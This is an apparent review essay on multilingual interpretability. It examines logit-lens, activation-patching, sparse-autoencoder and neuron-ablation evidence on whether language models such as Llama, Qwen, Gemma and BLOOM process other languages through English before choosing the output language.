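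The same team then trained Mistral to translate Swahili and Hindi questions into English, without showing it any answers. Afterwards, English was more prominent in the middle layers, and the model classified product reviews more accurately across 20 languages. The researchers interpret this as better alignment with English, but training a model to produce English will probably make English words more prominent under the lens. Training it to translate into Chinese instead improved average accuracy about as much, from 87.1% to between 90.0% and 90.6%, compared with between 89.1% and 90.8% for English. The increase in English in the middle layers may therefore be a side effect of the training rather than the reason for the improvement.

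In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) found much more English in later Qwen models. They gave Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. At each layer, they took the top token under the lens for every position in the answer, joined the tokens into words and ran a language detector on the words.

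In Qwen-3-32B, English dominated until about layer 55 of 64, when the language of the question became more probable. In Qwen-3-8B, English dominated most layers, and of the five languages only French partly recovered, after layer 25. In BLOOM, English stayed below 0.1, while the language of the question was strong up to about layer 10, weaker in the middle layers and strong again after layer 20. This pattern agrees with Wu and colleagues' results for BLOOM but not with Zhao and colleagues' finding of English in BLOOMZ.

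The team also tried code-switched prompts, with instructions in English and the question in another language. For Arabic, Hindi and Spanish questions, the probability of the question's language in BLOOM fell below 0.2 and recovered only partly. In both Qwen models, English now dominated the final layers too.

These curves are hard to interpret because the models often answered in English. Even when the whole prompt was in the question's language, Qwen-3-32B answered in that language only 0.3% of the time for Spanish, 0.9% for French, and between 48% and 69% for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The lens was therefore mostly applied to a model that was writing English, so we would expect English in the middle layers with or without a pivot. Code-switching lowered the share of answers in the question's language, averaged over the five languages, from 34% to 8% in Qwen-3-32B and from 62% to 29% in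 BLOOM. To find out whether English instructions change the middle layers as well as the output, Tamo and colleagues would need to look separately at the answers in the question's language.

Their other measurement avoids this problem because it uses the prompts instead of the answers. They averaged each prompt's vectors and compared the result with the average for its English version. In layers 6 to 55 of Qwen-3-32B, the cosine similarity was about 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. In BLOOM's middle layers, it was between 0.97 and 0.99, before falling to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi in the late layers. There is no baseline from unrelated prompts, and exam questions all have a similar format, which may account for some of the similarity. But prompts in different languages converge at least as closely in BLOOM as in Qwen,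 although the lens shows English in only one of the two models.

### Where the lens misreads a language

Some of these results depend on how languages are spelled and on how a model splits words into tokens.

The lens can't distinguish two languages that spell a word the same way. Schut and colleagues therefore marked words like "water", which is both Dutch and English, separately in their results. Their test list has 14 such words for Dutch, 16 for French and none for German. But the German list contains "Hand", "Film" and "Taxi", which differ from English only in the capital letter, so some of the apparent English routing in German could come from German words that look English.

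Words that begin the same way cause a similar problem. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Gao and colleagues chose Chinese, Japanese and Russian for their test of Mistral. Zhong and colleagues left out words that are identical in Japanese and Chinese, but kept pairs that share their first character. For example, "principle" is 原則 in Japanese, 原则 in Chinese and "principe" in French. A model about to write the Chinese word will also give some probability to the start of the Japanese one, and a model about to write the French word will do the same for the English one. LLM-jp shows this same pattern, so its apparent preference for the more closely related language may partly reflect shared spelling. Shared spelling may also partly explain the Japanese words in Aya's Chinese translations, since the researchers acknowledge that some overlap between the two languages probably remains in their data.

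Splitting a word into several tokens makes it harder for the lens to find. To handle longer words, Zhong and colleagues fed them in one token at a time and multiplied the probabilities at layer $i$:

$$P^{(i)}(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Here $p_k$ is the lens probability of token $x_k$ given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the word. Each factor is at most 1, so a word split into many tokens tends to score lower than a word that is a single token. Llama 2 breaks many Japanese characters into smaller codes, while Swallow and LLM-jp have larger vocabularies. Some of the extra Japanese in Swallow and LLM-jp may therefore come from their vocabularies and not from what their middle layers have learned. Token splitting seems to matter less in the results of Schut and colleagues. None of the Mandarin test words is a single token in Mixtral, compared with 50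 of 64 in Gemma, but the two models routed almost the same share of Mandarin words through English.

In the early layers, the lens often produces meaningless tokens, but a language detector whose probabilities must add up to 1 will still assign them to some language. In BLOOM, the lens often returns the input token, so the strong Hindi signal that Tamo and colleagues saw in the first ten layers may come from the Hindi that the model has just generated. The English detected in Qwen's early layers is no more reliable.

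The lens can only rank tokens in the vocabulary, so some token has to come first even if a middle-layer vector represents a concept that belongs to no language. Words can also appear in a different script. A search for the Hindi word पानी or its English translation, "water", would miss the romanised form "pani", and a language detector might assign it to the wrong language. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* cites *RomanLens* (2025), a study of romanised forms inside language models. If these forms are common, some of what looks like another language, or like no language at all, is the output language in Latin letters.

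The best evidence for English in the middle layers comes from Llama 2 and Mistral, where the lens shows the specific English translation of a Chinese or Japanese answer. Neither shared spelling nor a detector that must always pick a language can explain this. The effect of further training is also well supported, because Japanese appeared in Swallow's middle layers even on French cloze tasks, where neither the prompt nor the answer resembles Japanese. Aya's lower score for Mandarin is reasonably convincing too. The exact percentages are less reliable, and so is the absence of English in Qwen1.5, since the lens may decode that model poorly.

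### English that a model writes

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the question is in another language. This is easy to observe in the output, but it doesn't by itself show which language the middle layers resemble.

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) compared three models with 8 billion parameters: Qwen-3-8B, a Swallow model made by training Qwen-3-8B further on Japanese text, and CAT-Thinking, a version of that Swallow model trained with rewards for reasoning in Japanese. On a Japanese version of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 34% of Qwen's reasoning texts contained Japanese, compared with 73% of Swallow's and all of CAT-Thinking's. On the English version, only CAT-Thinking wrote any Japanese. A text counted as Japanese if it contained even one hiragana character, so the lower figures may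 include reasoning that was mostly in English.

Training data also affects which language a model reasons in. When Jinnai rewarded a model based on Swallow, which had further Japanese training, it reasoned entirely in Japanese within a few hundred steps. When Qwen-3-8B received the same rewards without that training, only 6 of 192 samples contained Japanese after 4,000 steps, and the count was still 6 after 15,000.

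Jinnai also applied the lens to the first token of the written reasoning. On the English questions, Swallow and CAT-Thinking had a similar balance of English and non-English tokens in most layers. They differed only in the last few, where Swallow moved towards English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it. Two models with similar middle layers can evidently write their reasoning in different languages. Jinnai concludes that the change in CAT-Thinking goes deeper than the surface, partly because its early layers showed mostly Japanese tokens in the example he inspected, but the layer-by-layer results fit a change near the output better.

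However, this test can't show what language CAT-Thinking reasons in. It doesn't distinguish Japanese from Chinese, because the two share so many characters. It also relies on the first token, which comes before any written work on the question. CAT-Thinking began 99.6% of its reasoning traces on these questions with a stock sentence about whether it was allowed to solve the problem.

A model takes each token it writes as input for the next step, so once it has written a few English sentences about a question in Japanese, its layers are processing English text. English in the middle layers at that point is therefore weak evidence of how the model handled the original question.

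Comparing scores doesn't resolve this. On most English tests, CAT-Thinking did about as well as the models that reasoned in English, but it did worse on Japanese science and mathematics questions. That could mean reasoning works better in English, but Jinnai suspects the cause is a lack of Japanese problems in the training data. Evidence from translation tools has a similar limit. If a model's answers agree less across languages when it can't call such a tool, translation was helping it. But a cleaner English question could help both a model that pivots through English internally and one that uses shared concepts.

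## Whether content is settled before the output language

If a model solves a problem first and translates the result afterwards, it should determine the content of its answer before it selects the output language. For the Swahili question about Roger's tennis balls, some layer should already represent "eleven" while the model could still answer in either Swahili or French. Knowing which language the middle layers resemble isn't enough to establish when the model selects the output language.

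Studies of factual recall seem to show that content is settled before the output language. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts, such as the main religion of Thailand, in six languages. They reasoned that if the model recalls facts in English, the logit lens should rank the English answer first in the middle layers, before the answer in the prompt's language appears. On Japanese prompts that the model answered correctly, the English answer began to rise around layer 10 and ranked first, on average, at layer 21 of 28. The Japanese answer overtook it only in the very last layers.

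Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, found a similar sequence in Llama 2 7B. From layer 12, the correct answer rose in the lens's ranking in both English and the target language, and the ranks of the two versions diverged only at layer 28 of 32. In BLOOM-560M, the corresponding layers were 15 and 19 of 24. The team also compared the final-token vectors of different prompts. Vectors for unrelated questions diverged around layer 9, and those for the capitals of two different countries from layer 12. Vectors for the same fact in two languages stayed similar until layer 28.

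Both results concern when a word of the target language becomes detectable, but the output language could be determined much earlier. An instruction to answer in Japanese could already be encoded in the vector without showing up under the lens or lowering the cosine similarity much. To find out when the output language is determined, researchers have to intervene at different layers and see which interventions change it.

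### Sentences that a model translates well in only one direction

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, did this with activation patching. Their main model was the base version of Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers. They looked for sentences that it translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, it may translate the Hindi version of a sentence into English well, but the Kashmiri version into Chinese badly. The two tasks differ only in their languages. For this pair of directions, they kept 500 sentences that scored at least 0.90 in the good direction and below 0.40 in the bad one on xCOMET-XL, an automatic measure of translation quality.

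They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time. Every prompt contained five example translations and ended with the name of the target language and a colon, so the copied vector always came from a colon. This avoided the problem of matching positions between languages. They applied the patch only while the model produced its first token.

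The study covers 22 pairs of translation directions. In seven of them, both directions share a target language, such as Kashmiri to English and Hindi to English. A patch can't change the output language in these pairs, so any improvement must come from better content. In the other 15 pairs the targets differ, so a patch can change the language as well. Nine of these pairs share a source language, and in the other six the sources also differ.

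### Four donor vectors

A patch might succeed because the donor vector contains the meaning of the sentence, or because it contains only a general signal such as "write English". To distinguish these explanations, Qian and Scherrer compared four donors. In the table, $h_i$ is the vector for sentence $i$ in the successful direction, $\tilde{h}_i$ is its vector in the failing direction, and a bar marks an average over all sentences in the pair.

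| Donor | Vector placed in the failing prompt | Content of sentence $i$ in the donor? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | $h_i$ | yes |
| Shuffled | $h_j$, from another sentence | no, that of sentence $j$ |
| Mean | $\gamma\,\bar{h}$, where $\gamma$ restores the typical length | no |
| Mean difference | $\tilde{h}_i + (\bar{h} - \bar{\tilde{h}})$ | no, but the failing prompt keeps its own vector |

If all four donors have the same effect, the effect can't depend on the content of the particular sentence. If the matched donor does better than the shuffled one, the donor vector must contain information about that sentence. The mean difference is a steering vector, so if it works as well as the others, a single direction is enough to produce the effect.

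### Results in Gemma-3-4B

In six pairs, the successful direction translates into English and the failing one into Chinese, Russian or Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. Qian and Scherrer measured how much closer a patch brought the output to the correct English translation, using chrF++, which scores overlap in characters and words from 0 to 100. Before layer 15, no donor raised the score by as much as two points, and the jump came between layers 15 and 16.

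| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the pair. The shuffled donor is the most informative because its vector came from a different sentence, yet the model produced English that resembled the translation of the sentence in the prompt. After layer 16, the model must therefore have taken the content from the rest of the prompt. This means a vector at the last position of that layer can set the output language to English without interfering with the content.

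One layer later, the content of the donor begins to matter. In the seven pairs with a shared target language, a matched donor at layer 17 improved the translation by 1.79 points, while a shuffled one worsened it by 2.35. The paired gap between the two donors rose from 0.43 points at layer 16 to 4.43 at layer 17 and persisted to layer 32. The improvement is small, perhaps because a single vector at the start of the output can't encode a whole sentence. The harm from the shuffled donor is at least as good a sign that content is present by layer 17.

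The contrast is much larger on Belebele, the reading-comprehension test, where Qian and Scherrer used questions that the model answered wrongly in one language and correctly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, about chance for four options. The patched model gave the same answer as the successful run 80% of the time at layer 17, up from 30% at layer 16.

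The answer is available halfway through the network, which supports "solve, then translate" in one respect. Qian and Scherrer also claim that English comes before content in this task. But the model answers with one of the letters A to D in every language, so Belebele can't show when the output language is chosen.

Patches changed the output language later and less often when the target language was not English. When the successful direction translated into Hindi, Chinese or Russian, for example, they mostly began to change it at layers 22 to 24, well after the content had arrived. At best, 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian.

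These low rates make it hard to say when Gemma chooses between related languages. A patch near the last layer almost determines the first token, because hardly any computation remains. If the patch doesn't turn the output into Swedish, that is probably because it affects only that token. The model generates the rest from the original prompt, which includes five translations into Nynorsk, and many Nynorsk and Swedish sentences could begin with the same word. Layer 24 may therefore be where the first word changes, and the choice of language may already be present at other positions.

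A patch also evidently takes effect earlier when the model has only a weak tendency to write in the original language. When the failing direction translated into Kashmiri, which Gemma writes very badly, all four donors changed the output language at layer 17, even though the new language wasn't English.

### Whether English is a default

The patches show that a request for English can take effect at layer 16, earlier than requests for most other languages. Qian and Scherrer call this early switch an English default, but the patches alone don't show a default, because all the donors in the six English pairs came from prompts that asked for English. If every prompt produced the same English default at layer 16, the donor and the vector it replaced would both contain it, and the patch would change nothing.

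The logit lens provides better evidence for a default. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the total probability of common English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 at layer 33. A request for English can't explain the rise, because the requested output was Nynorsk, but English words carried over from the source sentence might. The timing also differs from that of the patches, since the lens shows almost no English at layer 16.

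A different intervention supports the same conclusion. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a direction at each layer that separates English from Chinese and set the model's position along it to the average for the two languages. On Chinese prompts, Qwen 3.5-2B normally wrote 89% of its characters in Chinese. Doing this in early or middle layers made no difference, but in the last layer it cut the share to 17.6%, and the output shifted strongly towards English. In Llama-3.2-1B, the share fell from 93.4% to 26%. The models therefore seem to default to English when their position is midway between the two languages. However, the last layer is fragile, and steering there often made the models repeat themselves. The study also didn't test a pair without English, such as Chinese and Spanish, which would show whether the output still defaults to English.

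This kind of default would fit the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where languages other than English need additional features to promote their words. It could act late in the network, as in Srivastav's results, without requiring all the earlier computation to be in English.

### The same order in two other models

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the layer at which each effect begins, with relative depth in parentheses. The last row comes from the Nynorsk–Swedish and Ukrainian–Russian pairs.

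| Effect | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | 16 (0.47) | 18 (0.56) | 13 (0.41) |
| Content | 17 (0.50) | 19 (0.59) | 14 (0.44) |
| Choice between related languages | 24 (0.71) | 28 (0.88) | 24 (0.75) |

The order is the same in all three models, although the depths vary. But the switch to English and the arrival of content are always only one layer apart, which is weak evidence for two stages in distinct layers. Even in Gemma, the typical layer for the switch ranged from 15 to 17 across pairs, so the two may coincide in some pairs.

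The boundary is least clear in Llama, where the switch builds up gradually from layer 10 to layer 13. By layer 13, the matched donor already had an advantage of 0.74 points over the shuffled one. This was only 1.6% of the total effect at that layer, compared with 13% one layer later, so most of the patch's effect at layer 13 still doesn't depend on the sentence. The Llama results support the order of the stages, but the stages seem to overlap rather than change at a clear point.

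### A language switch that sparse features don't reproduce

In Gemma, adding the mean difference at layer 16 is enough to switch the output to English. One might expect this direction to consist of a few features, such as one for English text and one for Chinese text. Qian and Scherrer tested this with sparse autoencoders that have a dictionary of 262,000 features. They took the direction $r$ between the average successful and failing vectors and measured how much of it the $k$ highest-ranked features could rebuild:

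$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{\beta}\|r - X_k\beta\|^2}{\|r\|^2}$$

The columns of $X_k$ are the directions of those features, and $\beta$ contains the best-fitting weights. A value of 1 means the features rebuild the direction exactly. With 50 features, the value was 0.80 at layer 13, fell to 0.48 at layer 15, and then rose to 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The features describe the direction worst at the layers where the direction begins to switch the language.

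The researchers then tried to switch the language using only features they had checked by hand, three to seven per layer. They removed the features associated with the failing direction, added those associated with English, or did both. Patching with the matched, mean and mean-difference donors had produced English in 76% to 97% of outputs, but editing the selected features left the share at the unpatched level of 0% to 5%. Using four times the strength or a smaller dictionary didn't help.

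The pattern was reversed for related languages. Fifty features could rebuild 91% to 95% of the direction separating Nynorsk from Swedish, or Ukrainian from Russian, at layers 24 and 25, but no selected feature switched the output from one language to the other. Qian and Scherrer conclude that a distinction can be sparse without being causally effective at the last token, and vice versa.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. For English, the full vector worked and the features didn't, so the features must have left out something important. For related languages, even the full vector switched only 6% to 7% of outputs, compared with 0% to 3% without a patch, so the features had little effect to reproduce. Patching at every generated token would better test whether those features control the language.

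The autoencoders are more useful for checking at which layer content appears. Qian and Scherrer removed sentence-specific features from the matched donor and kept those active in at least 90% of sentences. This raised the chrF++ score by 4.60 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.58 points at layer 17 and by 18.48 at layer 28. At every layer, the score was lower still when they removed the same amount of other features at random. Sentence-specific features thus become useful at the same layer where the matched and shuffled donors start to give different results.

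These results depend on how well the autoencoders reconstruct the model's vectors. On Qian and Scherrer's measure, fidelity was 0.90 to 0.96 in Gemma but 0.45 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.26 to 0.55 in Llama. The selected features also failed to switch Qwen to English, but this is weak evidence because fidelity in Qwen was low. They did not run the test on Llama.

### Word order, language and concept

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) adds word order to the comparison. French usually puts an adjective after its noun, while Dutch puts it before. A model translating "I saw the green car" into French should therefore continue "J'ai vu la" with "voiture" (car), while one translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch should continue "Ik zag de" with "rode" (red). The team patched activations from the Dutch prompt into the French one in Llama 3 8B, at a single layer each time.

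| Patched layer | Most probable next word | What the patch changes |
|---|---|---|
| before 14 | voiture (French, "car") | nothing |
| from 14 | verte (French, "green") | word order |
| from 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | word order and language |
| from 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | word order, language and concept |

The intermediate outputs make this convincing. Neither prompt should lead to "verte" at that point, because the adjective should not follow "la" in this French phrase and the Dutch prompt calls for a Dutch word. The Dutch prompt seems to have determined that the adjective came first, and the French prompt everything else.

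The team also ran the test on Aya Expanse 8B and on mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model without a dominant language, using three kinds of construction. They recorded the layer at which patching most increased the probability of each type of word. Word order peaked first, then language, then concept in eight of the nine combinations of model and construction. The exception was Llama 3 on the order of subject, verb and object, where word order and language both peaked at layer 14.

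The count of eight out of nine overstates the evidence for word order as a separate stage. In mGPT, patching raised the probability of the word that differed only in word order by at most 0.02, and by 0.00 for two of the three constructions, which is too little to locate a peak clearly. The increase was between 0.05 and 0.10 in the other two models. In Aya's French–Dutch example, word order and language also change together at layer 15. In a small test on 27 natural sentences, Llama 3's effects for word order and language again peaked at the same layer.

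The concept appears late partly because of how this measure works. Replacing the vector after the last layer must produce the donor's next word, so the effect for "rode" will tend to peak near the end. The evidence that language comes first is that "groene", which combines the new language with the old concept, becomes probable at all.

Logit lens results offer some independent support for the early choice of word order. When Llama 3 translated "the red apple", its middle layers favoured the English word "apple" if the target language was French and "red" if it was German, matching which of the two words comes first in each language. This counts against a pivot in which the model first builds an English phrase and then translates it word by word from the beginning.

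### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies appear to disagree about whether content comes before language in almost the same model. Qian and Scherrer find content at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B and a later choice between related languages at layer 24. In Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, *Separating Syntax from Language* puts Dutch at layer 17, before the concept at layer 19.

Much of the disagreement disappears if English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script form a separate group. Qian and Scherrer found that in Gemma, requests for such languages took effect at layers 15 to 17, close to where content arrived. Dutch would belong to this group, so the French–Dutch example fits their early switch rather than the late one. So does the test by Dumas and colleagues, in which the output changed to Italian before the concept changed. However, apart from English, the evidence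 for this group in Qian and Scherrer's data seems to come from one pair, in which the successful direction was Russian to German. Swedish also uses Latin script and has plenty of training data, but it switched late, probably because the alternative was Nynorsk.

The team reported some of the word-order results separately for each direction, which allows a further check. The table shows where patching had its largest effect on language and how much it increased the probability of the word in the new language.

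| Model and construction | New output languages | Layer of largest language effect | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, verb and object | English, Russian, Chinese | 14 | 0.19 |
| | Japanese, Turkish | 16 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3, modal verb | English, German, Chinese | 16 | 0.28 |
| | Turkish | 17 | 0.12 |
| Aya Expanse, verb and object | English, Russian, Chinese | 16 | 0.43 |
| | Japanese, Turkish | 19 | 0.15 |
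| Aya Expanse, modal verb | English, German, Chinese | 19 | 0.45 |
| | Turkish | 20 | 0.36 |

In both models, the groups that include English change earlier and more strongly. In mGPT, whose middle layers show no English under the lens, these groups don't change earlier. This is expected if English has a head start in models that favour it, but the groups also differ in word order, which could affect the timing.

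However, the delay for Japanese and Turkish is only one to three layers, and the language effect still peaks well before the concept effect, which peaks at layer 24 or later in every row. The noun-phrase tests are even harder to reconcile with a late choice of language. None of them has English as an output language, and half of the new languages are Russian and Chinese, yet the language effect peaked at layer 16 in Llama 3 and the concept effect at layer 25. Setting English and Latin-script languages apart therefore explains the French–Dutch case but doesn't remove the conflict.

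The remaining difference probably comes from what each study counts as a change of language. *Separating Syntax from Language* measures the probability of one word, in prompts that already contain the beginning of the translation. Qian and Scherrer start before the first word and look at the language of the whole output. A patch at layer 16 might make a Russian word more likely without making the model write a Russian sentence. The two studies also use different thresholds for content. The first sign that a donor's sentence matters will appear at an earlier layer than the one where "red" overtakes "green".

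Srivastav's steering results suggest that even within one model, the choice of language isn't tied to a single layer. In Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23. Steering from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and again at 17 to 21, and steering from Spanish to English worked at layers 12 to 17.

### What counts as content

The apparent counterexample to the order Dumas and colleagues reported comes from factual recall. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) patched the last token of English prompts into prompts in other languages. They mainly studied two multilingual models, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion).

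Suppose the team patches a vector from the English prompt "France's capital is" into the model's run on the Spanish for "The capital of Italy is". If the model answers "Rome", the vector has supplied only the language, and if it answers "París", the vector has supplied only the answer. The team often saw the first kind of result and rarely the second, so the language was in place before the answer.

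In another test, the two prompts were about different attributes of the same country. Patching one layer's vector from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The official language of France is" could make the model answer "París". The patched vector supplied the question about a capital, while the output language still came from the Spanish prompt. In these two models, the last position therefore receives the question first, then the output language, and then the answer.

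Whether content comes before language therefore depends on whether "content" means the question or the answer. If it means the answer, Fierro and colleagues agree with Dumas and colleagues. The question is the same in every translation prompt Dumas and colleagues use, so those prompts can't show when the model determines it. Word order may be like the question here, because whether a noun or an adjective comes next determines which part of the meaning the model has to retrieve.

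This agreement has two limits. In mT5, which has a separate encoder, the question and the language reached the last position at about the same time. And every donor prompt was in English, so every change of language was a change to English, which had the earliest switch in Qian and Scherrer's results.

### Separate components and the limits of patching

A model could also process content and language with separate components in the same layers. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for such components by corrupting the example translations in a prompt. They replaced the examples with correct translations into other languages to find attention heads that matter for the output language, and with unrelated sentences in the right language to find heads that matter for meaning. They then set one head at a time to its average activation on intact prompts.

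In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning had a Jaccard index of 0.13, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets. The two sets were therefore mostly different, sharing about 23% of their heads, compared with about 5% for random sets. Disabling the language heads left the model unable to translate into the correct language. This is closer to selective damage than anything in the layer-by-layer results, and it doesn't require language and content to occupy different layers.

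The layer-by-layer results are weaker evidence for separable stages because both main studies patch only the last position of the prompt. As Qian and Scherrer acknowledge, such patches show when information is available at that position, not where the model computed it. The model could have worked out the meaning of a Hindi sentence at the positions of the Hindi words well before layer 17, where attention brings it to the final colon. It may also have solved a Belebele question at another position before the answer reaches the last one.

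"Solve, then translate" could therefore still describe the order in which models compute, even though English comes before content at the last position. Patching makes it unlikely that the middle layers work without any record of the output language. In several models, that record can change the output before the answer reaches the position where the model uses it. Words in the output language usually become visible through the lens later, which is why the whole choice of language looks late.

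## Whether language-specific neurons carry the stages

Patching at the end of a prompt shows when the output language takes effect there, but not which parts of the network set it. Several teams have looked for those parts among individual neurons. If the staged account is right, neurons specific to one language should be common in the early layers, which interpret the input, and in the late layers, which produce the output, but rare in between. Most studies report roughly this pattern, but how well it holds depends on the model and on how the researchers choose the neurons.

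### Selecting neurons by how often they are active

In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) proposed a selection rule called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It considers only the feed-forward blocks and counts a neuron as active on a token if its activation function outputs a value above zero. For neuron $j$ in layer $i$, let $p^k_{i,j}$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which the neuron is active. Dividing by the sum over all languages turns these shares into a distribution, and the entropy of that distribution is the neuron's score:

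$$p'^{\,k}_{i,j} = \frac{p^k_{i,j}}{\sum_{k'} p^{k'}_{i,j}}, \qquad \text{LAPE}_{i,j} = -\sum_k p'^{\,k}_{i,j} \log p'^{\,k}_{i,j}$$

A low score means most of the neuron's activity comes from one or two languages. Tang and colleagues estimated the shares from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. They also required a neuron's activation probability in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In Llama 2 70B, this meant being active on more than 51.5% of tokens.

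The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works with four languages, for which the highest possible entropy is 1.39.

| Neuron | English | French | Chinese | Indonesian | Entropy | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 | yes, for French |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.38 | no |
| C | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.40 | no, too rarely active |
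| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.10 | no |

The four values for neuron A add up to 0.66, so French accounts for 0.60/0.66, or 91%, of the distribution, and the entropy is low. Neuron B is active about equally often in every language. Neuron C has the same entropy as A because dividing by the total removes the overall level of activity, so only the threshold excludes it. Neuron D is inactive only on Chinese text, which makes it a good indicator of Chinese, but LAPE treats it as a fairly general neuron.

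The score also depends on which languages the researchers include. A neuron that is active on French and Romanian looks specific to French if the sample contains no Romanian.

### Where the neurons lie

LAPE selected about 23,000 neurons in Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers. Tang and colleagues describe the distribution of these neurons across layers as a skewed U. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. The U shape is less clear when the layer counts are added up. The shares below count a neuron once for each language it serves.

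| Layers of Llama 2 70B | Share of language-specific neurons |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 22% |
| 3–47 | 14% |
| 48–76 | 45% |
| 77–80 | 19% |

The largest group is spread over layers 48 to 76, which include most of the layers where Wendler and colleagues saw English words under the lens. They tested translation into Chinese, and Chinese neurons are indeed scarce until the last few layers. But French, Spanish and Indonesian neurons become much more common from about layer 50 and peak near layer 60. If these neurons produce the output language, they start doing so well before it appears under the lens.

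The early group is largely missing from several other models. In BLOOM 7B, LAPE selected only five neurons in the first nine layers, and 83% of the total were in the last four of its 30 layers. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, applied LAPE to the same seven languages in two newer models. The first layer had 39 language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and none in Mistral Nemo 12B, compared with over 1,100 in Llama 2 7B.

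BLOOM's middle layers represent translations similarly, as Wu and colleagues found, even though LAPE finds almost no language-specific neurons in its early layers. This counts against Tang and colleagues' suggestion that the U shape arises because early layers need such neurons to map different languages into a shared space. The early group in Llama 2 may have more to do with tokenisation. That model's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens breaks many non-English words into pieces that the first layers have to reassemble, and the other three models have much larger vocabularies.

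### What switching the neurons off does

Tang and colleagues tested the neurons by switching them off. Perplexity rose mainly for the language whose neurons were off, but other languages were affected more when the model wrote longer answers. The team asked Llama 2 70B open-ended questions in six languages and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. Switching off a language's neurons lowered that language's score by 1.4 points on average and the scores of the other five by 0.6, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference on average. With the Spanish neurons off, the French score fell from 4.19 to 2.57, nearly as low as the 2.50 it reached with the French neurons off.

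In one example, the team switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese and asked the model about climbing Everest. It answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English, but it still described a climber's excitement at the summit. The model lost control of the language but kept the content, and separable stages require this kind of selective damage to be possible. However, they switched off neurons in all layers at once, so the experiment can't show whether early and late neurons do different jobs.

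Raising the neurons' activity had the opposite effect. Llama 2 70B answered only 40% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian, but 99% when the team raised the activity of the Indonesian neurons to its average for that language. For Vietnamese, the share rose from 60% to 97%.

### Controlling the output language

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, used a rule that would also select neuron D. They averaged each neuron's output over a text and used the average as a score for whether the text is in, say, French. Average precision measures how well these scores rank French texts above all others. They selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, whose values tend to be low on French text and higher on other text.

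Kojima and colleagues found both groups mostly in the first and last few layers of XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2. This included BLOOM's early layers, where LAPE found almost nothing, although Kojima and colleagues used smaller versions of BLOOM. They also seem to have searched more of the network. They count 1.36 million neurons in Llama 2 7B, compared with about 352,000 for LAPE, and the larger count matches the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward matrices.

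To control the output language, they fixed all 2,000 neurons at their median values for the target language and let the model write without a prompt. Averaged over six languages, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM-564M and from 12% to 93% in BLOOM-1b7, but only from 15% to 36% in Llama 2 7B. Sometimes the low-scoring neurons had the larger effect. BLOOM wrote Chinese 1% of the time when they fixed only the top 1,000 neurons, and 89% of the time when they fixed only the bottom 1,000.

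Fixing the language-specific neurons worked much better on Llama 2 when the task was translation. The prompt asked for a translation into "a target language" without naming one. With the German neurons held fixed, the share of German outputs rose from 0% to 66%, and the translations were reasonably good. XGLM and BLOOM also wrote in the target language more often, but most of that output was not a translation. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch".

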